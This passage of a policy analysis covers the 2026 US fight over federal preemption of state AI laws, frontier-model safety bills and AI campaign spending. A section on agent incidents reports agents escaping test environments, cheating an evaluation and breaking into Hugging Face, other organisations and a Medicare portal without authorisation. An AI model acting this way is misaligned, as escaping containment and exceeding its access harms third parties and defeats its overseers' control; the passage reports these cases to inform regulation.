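Two other Democrats, two other Republicans and two trade groups for software and technology companies supported the draft. The AFL-CIO, the country's main union federation, opposed any limit on state power over AI. Public Citizen and Public Knowledge, two consumer groups, also objected. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the Democrats who chair their party's AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". One of them, Ted Lieu of California, had led a bipartisan AI task force with Obernolte in the previous Congress.

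A group of 203 state legislators from 42 states asked Congress on June 16 to remove the freeze. They included 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, Fiefia among them. The next day, a group of Massachusetts organisations wrote to Trahan, a representative from their state, with a similar request, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

The critics had a good argument that the trade was unbalanced, because the freeze on state laws covered far more than the federal rules did. Trahan's office acknowledged that the freeze would displace a California law on disclosing training data and parts of another on labelling AI-generated content, while the draft's audits dealt with catastrophic risk. Bullock, who works at a law and AI institute, called the draft the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed but thought its preemption of state laws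 made it harmful overall.

### The FRONTIER Act

The draft covered so many subjects that up to eight House committees could have claimed jurisdiction over it, so Obernolte and Trahan broke it up. The House Science Committee approved eleven bills in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The safety rules became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which three members of each party introduced on July 23. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill's requirements depend on a developer's size. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to publish a report on the model's abilities and risks and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. Companies that have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion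 on AI development over three years would also have to publish a safety plan and undergo a yearly audit.

A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and more than $10 billion in spending would have to hire a licensed verifier to assess its models continually. The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a material risk that a single incident of certain kinds would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophe would have 72 hours to alert the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's development or release.

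The new bill restricted states less. States could not impose new obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk reports, outside audits or incident reporting. They could still regulate companies that use AI, protect children and enforce general laws such as those against fraud. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the federal reports and sue companies that broke the federal rules. After these changes, Public Knowledge dropped its opposition and backed the bill, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

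Other critics were only partly satisfied. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) complained that state laws would lose force immediately while the market for verifiers would take years to develop. The bill gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write its main rules and gives large developers a year to publish a plan and hire an auditor. ARI also objected that the limit on states no longer had an end date and that whistleblowers had no way to report violations.

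An amendment could fix the timing by having the federal rules and the limits on state laws take effect together. The choice of enforcer is harder to fix, because the official in charge would be an under secretary whom Trump's Commerce Secretary appoints. Democrats would be exchanging laws enforced by state officials, many of them Democrats, for rules enforced by a department they are now investigating over chip exports. A Democrat could reject that exchange without disliking Republicans in general.

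### From a ceiling to a floor

Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, but Democrats won the House, and on November 19 Trahan published an outline of a revised bill. It would override only state laws that protect people less than the federal one. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she also plans to expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte has not signed on, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The old bill expires when the new Congress opens on January 3, so she will have to find sponsors again either way.

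| Proposal | What states would give up | Federal duties in return | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Almost all AI laws, for ten years | None | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Laws the administration can defeat in court or deter by withholding money | None | No court has ruled |
| Draft, June 2026 | Laws on model development, for three years | Safety plans, audits every six months | Sponsors split it up |
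| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on catastrophic-risk reports, audits and incidents, with no end date | Safety plans, yearly audits, continual checks on the largest firms, emergency orders | No House vote |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only weaker laws | Much the same, plus audits of self-improvement and wider incident reporting | Obernolte has not signed on |

The July bill set a federal ceiling on certain state rules, and the revision sets a floor. If federal law gave developers 10 days to report a safety incident, while three states gave them 3, 15 and 30 days, a ceiling would let a company report once, within 10 days. A floor would remove the 15-day and 30-day rules but keep the 3-day rule, so the company would still have to meet the strictest deadline, and another state could later set an even shorter one. A floor therefore relieves companies mainly of the least demanding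 state rules.

Under a floor, courts would also have to decide which of two laws is more protective. One state might require a brief report within three days and another a thorough one within twenty. A company would not know its duties until the courts ruled.

Trahan's revision removes most of what Republicans would gain from the trade. In the bargaining model, Obernolte's gain shrinks to almost nothing, so he would have reason to refuse even if he did not mind Democrats gaining. When his office announced the bill in July, it stressed that a uniform national standard would prevent a "patchwork" of state rules. A floor cannot provide that uniformity.

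### Why the deal changed

If party identity were the main obstacle, Democrats should have disliked the bill because a Republican helped to write it. The Democratic commission's blunt dismissal of the June draft is weak evidence of this, although its members were also preparing their party's own AI plan and may have resented a rival. Most of the other evidence suggests that identity was not the main obstacle. State legislators of both parties objected to the same clause in almost equal numbers. Public Knowledge changed its position when the terms changed, though the sponsors stayed the same. In September, Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, still told an audience, "We need to get Jay's legislation done."

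A stronger bargaining position explains the timing better. Trahan published her outline 16 days after the election. She did not reject federal ceilings on principle, since she had signed the July bill and praised its "single, clear national standard" in a statement that month. In June, Axios had predicted that a Democratic House would make fewer concessions on preemption. Progressives at home were also pressing her, and the election probably made it harder to tell them that she had to accept Republican terms to get a bill through the House.

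Trahan's position is weaker than it looks, because the Senate's 60-vote rule and the president's veto remain. A bill with no Republican sponsor can pass the House but probably not the Senate. The floor may therefore be an opening offer, which she could later exchange for tougher duties on developers. If she does, that will be strong evidence that bargaining power drove the revision. If she refuses any ceiling on state laws, pressure from her party or a change of conviction will be the better explanation.

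The disagreement about state power is also real and divides both parties. Adam Thierer, a supporter of preemption, told the House Judiciary Committee that AI becomes more useful as more people use it, so conflicting state rules hold back the whole national market. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, puts the federal government's savings from preemption at about $600 billion through 2035, mostly from extra tax revenue due to faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, shares the worry about a "fifty-state patchwork", and Colorado's Democratic governor had supported a moratorium.

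Fiefia replies that states can try out different rules and show Congress which ones work. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he told a panel in Washington on December 1, criticising the proposed freeze. His argument is stronger for a subject that changes quickly, because a mistaken federal rule would bind everyone until Congress corrected it. The argument for uniformity is stronger for frontier models, which a developer cannot easily build differently for each state. Fiefia accepts part of this. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to Washington and keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. This division is close to the one in the July bill.

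Republicans who objected to the moratorium could provide a clearer test of whether dislike of the other party affects votes. Hawley and others wanted to keep state protections, and a federal floor would leave the stronger ones in place. If they vote against Trahan's revision without objecting to its duties on developers, dislike of the sponsor's party will be a more plausible reason than it is now.

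### Agreeing on what to block

The 99 senators who voted to strike the moratorium left every state law as it was, so they didn't have to decide which laws should survive or what federal rules should replace them. A senator protecting Tennessee's musicians could vote with one protecting California's safety rules. Writing a federal law requires senators to make those decisions, and the opponents of preemption want quite different things.

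| Opponent of the moratorium or the June freeze | What they want instead |
|---|---|
| Marsha Blackburn | Federal duties for large frontier developers, in place of state laws on catastrophic risk |
| Doug Fiefia | Federal rules on catastrophic risk, with other protections left to the states |
| Public Knowledge | The narrower preemption in the July bill |
| ARI | Faster federal oversight, an end date for preemption and protection for whistleblowers |
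| EPIC | A federal law that matches the strongest state protections |
| AFL-CIO | No limit on state power over AI |

Sen. Blackburn led the Republican revolt in 2025, yet the package her office later published would itself preempt state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. In exchange, it would require safety protocols, public reports on models and regular reports to the Department of Homeland Security. She objected less to preemption itself than to preemption that left children and artists unprotected. A deal with her looks possible on the July terms but not on the AFL-CIO's.

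Procedure also makes it easier to block a policy than to pass one. Striking the moratorium required only 51 votes, fewer than a new law usually needs. Each group in the table can join a coalition against a proposal without giving anything up. But if Trahan moves towards the AFL-CIO to build support for a bill, she loses Obernolte, and if she moves towards Obernolte, she loses much of her own party.

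Democrats also disagree among themselves about which AI legislation to pursue. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists several rival plans, including the superintelligence ban from Sanders and Casar, Lieu's bill to require a shutdown capability, and Ro Khanna's bill to prohibit self-improving models until federal safeguards exist. Some incoming committee leaders are resisting a special AI panel because it would take subjects away from their committees. None of the three speakers at the December panel discussion expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

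### Money on both sides

Campaign money is another possible explanation for the fight over state laws. In August 2025, the month after the Senate removed the moratorium, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees that wants a light national framework. Its largest named donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. A rival network, Public First, supports candidates who want stricter rules, and its main committee raised about half of its money from Anthropic.

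| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | $125 million by the end of 2025 | $80 million |
| Spent on the 2026 midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

The fundraising totals come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), which reviewed federal filings, and the rest from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). The first total is Leading the Future's count of money across its whole network, while its main committee's filing showed $50.3 million, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). The network also has separate arms for Democratic and Republican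 candidates and a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors.

Bores, a Democratic state legislator, wrote New York's law on frontier models, and the industry network Leading the Future made him its main target. He lost a House primary in Manhattan in June and blamed AI "oligarchs". But his supporters at Public First outspent the network by almost two to one, so money alone cannot explain the result. The attack may have worked better as a warning to other lawmakers. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, told Wired that the network wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers out of regulating AI.

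The November results weakened the warning. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who championed state AI laws in California and Colorado, won House seats with Public First's help. Most of Leading the Future's candidates in close races lost, so its 41 wins mainly reflect its preference for safe seats. Two linked committees spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost in a state Trump had carried by 18 points. According to HR NEWS's summary of an Intercept analysis of federal filings, the two AI networks put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general elections. The primary money mostly went towards influencing what kind of Democrat or Republican would win.

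This spending does not fully explain the deadlock, because the industry network wanted a federal law and so had no reason to block every deal. Lobbying explains why preemption keeps returning after each defeat. It explains the changes to the House bill less well, because both the July text and the November outline moved away from what companies wanted.

Obernolte's position is harder to separate from campaign money. Leading the Future supported him in his June primary as one of its "proven legislative champions", according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026). It had pledged $750,000 across several House primaries in California and Washington state, including his. His refusal to back a floor suits Leading the Future, but donors often support politicians who already agree with them. Some critics of the bill also have ties to political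 money, including Brad Carson, the president of ARI, who co-founded Public First.

Both networks support candidates from both parties, so their contest is mainly about preemption rather than party. The largest donors, however, gave mostly to Republicans. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million during the campaign, and Brockman and his wife gave $50 million. If voters come to see preemption as something Republican donors bought, Democrats will find it harder to accept even on good terms.

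Some Democrats have reason to worry about challengers from the left. Guardrails Alliance, which opposes candidates backed by the AI industry, spent over $1 million against Representative Jimmy Gomez of California and another $300,000 on Angela Gonzalez-Torres, the fellow Democrat who defeated him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Trahan published her revision about two weeks later. There is no evidence that his defeat influenced her, but a Democrat who signs a deal the industry likes now risks the kind of campaign that Leading the Future ran against Bores.

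## Safety rules for frontier models and AI agents

In July 2026, Obernolte and Trahan agreed on the duties their bill would put on frontier developers, and they now disagree mostly about state law. Legislators of both parties in several states have voted for similar duties, and pairs of Republicans and Democrats in Congress have proposed many more.

### What the rules require

In a safety plan, a developer explains how it tests a model for dangerous abilities, what it will do if it finds them and how it protects the model from theft. Incident reporting requires the developer to tell the government when something goes badly wrong. An outside auditor checks whether the developer follows the plan. Human-override rules require companies to keep the ability to shut a system down. Other rules keep children away from companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner.

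California's SB 53, the first state law of this kind, covers anyone who trains a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety plan, follow it and report on each new model. The law sets no safety standard, so a company can comply by following a weak plan. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

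These rules have no long partisan history, partly because they are new. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, was the first major attempt. The four triggers that Jacobson and colleagues identified in state AI bills are also mostly absent. The rules aim to prevent catastrophes, which do not raise the question of race, and they mainly require paperwork from a handful of very large companies. No established committee or lobby has fought over them for decades, as insurers and civil rights groups have over insurance.

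The parties' approaches to regulating AI have not settled. In April 2026 Reason, a libertarian magazine, observed that Republican bills in Congress tended to regulate the models themselves, while Democratic bills tended to punish people who misused them. By autumn, many Democrats were proposing to regulate the models too, and some wanted to ban the most powerful ones.

### Votes in California, New York and Illinois

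The California Senate approved the final text of SB 53 in September 2025 by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Republicans held 10 of the 40 seats, so eight votes against is about what a near party-line vote would produce. The law is often described as a consensus measure, and the Senate passed an earlier version 37–0 in May. That vote came before a group of experts convened by Newsom published the report on which the final text is based, and before the sponsor, Scott Wiener, amended the bill in July.

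The Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 7, with 14 members not voting. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists four of the Assembly's 20 Republicans as voting yes: Diane Dixon, Kate Sanchez, Jeff Gonzalez and Natasha Johnson. The other 16 voted no or did not vote.

Opposition grew even though the bill became weaker over the summer. Legislators dropped a requirement for outside audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Anthropic supported the bill, but several trade groups still opposed it or wanted further changes. One explanation is that the concessions addressed companies' complaints rather than Republican legislators'. Another is that Republicans were coming to see opposition to state AI laws as their party's position, since Trump's allies in Congress had tried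 to block such laws that summer.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Alex Bores, by wide margins in June 2025. Democrats held about two-thirds of the seats in each chamber, so wide margins required few Republican votes. Before the law was final, New York aligned it with California's. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, neither law kept the audits that advocates wanted.

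Illinois did require audits, and its vote was the closest to unanimous. SB 315 passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 in May 2026, according to Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Democrats held 40 of the 59 Senate seats and 78 of the 118 House seats, so at least 12 Republican senators and 32 Republican representatives must have voted for it. Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, signed it in July.

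| Law | Lower chamber | Upper chamber | Republicans in favour | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 59–7 | 29–8 | Four in the Assembly, two at most in the Senate | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 110–0 | 52–5 | At least 32 in the House and 12 in the Senate | Yearly, from 2028 |

Illinois legislators amended the bill to address concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, a safety group and the state's emergency agency. The amendments clarified who could act as an auditor, protected companies' confidential information and stated that private citizens could not sue. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. TechNet, which represents technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. This objection gave Republicans a respectable argument for opposing a Democratic bill, but almost none of them used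 it.

Illinois Republicans voted for SB 315 even though Democrats led it in both chambers, which suggests that hostility to the sponsor's party was not decisive. The amendments and the companies' support better explain the result. Supporting the bill also had little downside for Republicans, because they could not have stopped it and no large AI company was threatening to campaign against them over it.

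No Republican-led state had passed a comparable law by the summer of 2026. The closest attempt was Doug Fiefia's bill in Utah, which stalled after the White House objected. Republican legislators had found the policy acceptable until their party's president opposed it. This is the clearest case in this field of a party leader stopping a bill, although the White House also had a policy reason because it wanted no state rules on AI development.

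### Bills in Congress and their status

AI bills often have sponsors from both parties and still fail. When Democrats last controlled the Senate, bills on deceptive AI in elections, safeguards for high-risk systems and personal data all failed despite bipartisan support. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) partly blame Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, for holding nine private forums with technology executives and others instead of public hearings. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images posted without consent, was the only bill in the law firm Steptoe's selective *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) to have become law by August.

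The table lists the main frontier and agent bills with sponsors from both parties, apart from the FRONTIER Act.

| Measure | Lead sponsors | What it would do | Federal body in charge | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Make developers share information on frontier models before deployment | Energy Department | No floor vote |
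| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Make companies keep the ability to shut systems down | Homeland Security | In committee |
| American AI Security Act | Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R) | Require a government review before release | Commerce and the National Security Agency | In committee |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R) | Set standards for tracking and controlling agents | National Institute of Standards and Technology | No floor vote |
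| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs (D), Maloy (R), Beyer (D) | Require safety plans, incident reports and more openness | Not yet specified | Outline only |

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's AI evaluation bill would give the government unusually wide powers. The Energy Department could eventually take over a technology if it judged certain disasters likely enough, according to Reason. The two senators asked congressional leaders for a vote in September but did not get one.

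The GUARD Act, another Hawley bill, would ban AI companions for minors and make chatbot companies verify every user's age. By April, eight Democratic and four Republican senators had co-sponsored it, and Reason rated it the AI bill of that period most likely to become law. Opposition comes more from civil-liberties groups than from either party. The Electronic Frontier Foundation warns that age checks could link every conversation with a chatbot to a person's verified identity. An age-checking company used by TikTok, Uber and X had already left identity data exposed for more than a year.

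Child safety is also one of the few subjects here on which the White House has asked Congress to act. Its March framework called for protecting children and limiting electricity costs, among other things. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Owen Daniels of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggests that Democrats align their bills with that framework, though he doubts this would satisfy their voters. A chatbot bill could fit the framework more easily than a rule on frontier models.

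The House has passed one incident-reporting programme, as part of the annual defence bill. It would track and fix faults only in AI systems that the Defense Department develops, buys or uses, according to MeriTalk. The vote shows almost nothing about support for the programme, because members were voting on $1.15 trillion of military spending. The programme will become law only if the final text includes it.

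Three House members published the outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19. In the press release *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, described civil penalties, emergency powers over dangerous models and a federal floor. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, said it would leave "room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". The two seem to agree on state power for different reasons. Jacobs wants states to be able to adopt stronger protections, while Maloy emphasises her own state's freedom to choose. Such differences usually cause trouble when the bill itself is drafted, which they had not yet done.

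Senate negotiations have gone less well. Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were revising a safety bill that Thune and Klobuchar had introduced in 2023. Senators debated a duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). The draft would also have let the federal government block unsafe models and override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the end of September the talks had stalled, and Cruz said, "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

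### The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus

On the day the SAFE AI outline appeared, Beyer also launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The caucus is an informal group of members with no power to approve bills, but it plans to endorse legislation and to bring developers, experts and officials together to brief Congress after serious incidents.

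The AI safety caucus has three co-chairs and 26 founding members, of whom 21 are Democrats and eight are Republicans. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, considered the number of Republicans notable, given the White House's opposition to regulating AI. The eight are still fewer than one in 20 House Republicans. Three of them come from Utah, which has only four House seats. The White House's treatment of Fiefia's bill may have influenced them, but none of the three gave it as a reason in the launch statement.

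The list also includes people with incompatible plans. Greg Casar and Yassamin Ansari want to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development, while Obernolte wants national rules that limit the states. The caucus's founding statement, *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026), commits members to "targeted guardrails" and criticises a choice between "doing nothing and banning AI altogether". Members who want a ban could join because the caucus does not ask them to support a particular bill.

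### How lawmakers responded to the agent incidents

In July 2026 an experimental OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agent was trying to cheat on an evaluation, and nobody had told it to attack the company. Anthropic then disclosed three cases in which its models had left test environments and gained unauthorised access to other organisations. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

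Members of both parties who wanted rules responded in much the same way. Ted Lieu and Moran introduced their shutdown bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Gottheimer and Lawler cited the breach when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September. That month, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that attacks by rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about what agents could do, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. These lawmakers disagree about remedies, but each of their bills has sponsors from both parties.

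Although members shared their alarm, the party leaders who schedule votes did not agree on a response. Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress should "not smother American innovation", and the House left for a six-week recess without acting. Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. Later in September he and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a voluntary accord that relies mostly on internal and external auditors, and he has encouraged the industry to police itself. Democratic leaders promised to make AI a priority for their new majority, and Democrats sent the October letter asking five companies to report unintended actions by their systems.

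In a partly comparable Australian case, an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June, but the government was not told until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable", although he described its direct effects as minor. In the United States, the press statements for the caucus and the new agent bills instead cite the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases. The Australian breach is a good argument for incident reporting, because with a 15-day deadline the government would have learned of it in June or July.

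But the existing rules might have missed both breaches. Under California's law, most kinds of critical safety incident must involve death, injury or catastrophic damage, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, unless this happens in a test meant to provoke deception. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) points out a similar gap in Lieu and Moran's bill. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to outside customers, whereas the Hugging Face breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model.

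Legislators could close these gaps by requiring reports of any unauthorised access by an agent, even if no one was harmed. Companies would then have to report far more often, and some of the industry support that made the state laws easy to pass might disappear.

### Liability, licensing and enforcement

The three state laws avoid one of the hardest questions, whether to allow private lawsuits, by letting only the state attorney general enforce them. In Congress, Hawley and the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin sponsor the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue developers and deployers over harm from AI products. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have a narrower bill on hacking by agents, the AI Agent Accountability Act, according to Crowell & Moring. The magazine Reason objects that society does not generally blame toolmakers for what criminals do with their tools. That argument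 is weaker when an agent hacks a company without instructions, because there is no human criminal to blame. Liability also divides Republicans, since Hawley's proposals are hard to reconcile with the party's traditional dislike of lawsuits against business.

Trump's June order, which set up the voluntary reviews, expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, under which a company needs government permission before it releases a model. Gottheimer and Lawler's American AI Security Act would make a review compulsory. The National Security Agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to check a model for dangerous cyber, chemical, biological or radiological abilities, and the company would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing it. If the agency missed its deadline, the company could release the model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory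 AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

That default makes the bill milder than a full licence, because officials could not block a release indefinitely by delaying. Putting the NSA in charge may also help win Republican votes, because it makes the bill a matter of national security rather than consumer protection. Many Republicans have already defied the White House over chip exports, a national security issue, but they tend to resist new consumer protection rules.

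Lawmakers have not settled who would enforce the rules, as the range of agencies in the table suggests. Sanders and Casar would create a new department. Each choice of agency gives a different congressional committee a claim to the bill. Cruz says that a plan to take AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense", and some incoming Democratic committee leaders agree. Staffing is also a concern. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen said of one bipartisan federal proposal that without staff to enforce it, "it's just words on paper", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

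### The charge of regulatory capture

In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. David Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules to serve itself, for example by making compliance too expensive for smaller competitors.

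There is little evidence that large companies support these rules to hold back small competitors. The main duties in the California and Illinois laws apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, so startups avoid nearly all of them. The charge that large companies support mild rules to avoid strict ones is stronger. OpenAI has endorsed the state framework as the basis of a de facto national standard, and SB 53 became much weaker before it passed. But OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, which requires audits that other companies resisted.

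Many advocates of regulation share Sacks's suspicion of the companies but reach the opposite conclusion. In a September letter to Senate leaders, which ARI published, signatories from Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies asked for safety standards set by "the government, not AI companies". They also wanted compulsory independent audits and federal minimum standards that left stronger state laws in place. Sacks would reduce the risk of capture by having fewer rules, while these groups would keep companies from writing the rules. Because the signatories come from left and right, party labels do not predict this dispute well either.

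### Shared aims, a new issue or cheap votes?

Shared aims explain part of the agreement. Illinois Republicans went beyond expressing concern and voted for binding duties and fines of up to $3 million, and Lawler is willing to impose a review that his president has ruled out. Both parties want to know when an agent attacks someone, and neither has a principled reason to oppose finding out. In hiring, by contrast, they disagree on principle about unequal results.

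The newness of the issue probably helped at first, when neither party had told its members what position to take, but it explains less as time passes. Trump gave Republicans a clear cue in September, but Lawler still introduced his mandatory review in November, and eight House Republicans joined the caucus nine days later. Defying Trump had perhaps become easier by then, because his party had just lost both chambers.

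The best explanation for why agreement in Congress looks so wide is that members have not had to cast a politically risky vote. Neither chamber has held a floor vote on a stand-alone bill containing a mandatory rule for frontier models. Members can respond to public alarm at little risk by sponsoring bills that leaders will not schedule. State legislatures did hold votes, but major companies supported the laws that passed, and Democrats would have passed them without Republican votes. In Utah, where Republican votes would have decided the outcome and the White House objected, the bill died.

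A House vote in 2027 on compulsory review, with Trump threatening a veto, would be a much harder test. Democrats would need 30 Republican votes to override him. Even if all eight Republicans in the caucus returned and voted for it, about 22 more votes would have to come from Republicans who have so far avoided publicly supporting the cause, although many of them have voted for chip controls.
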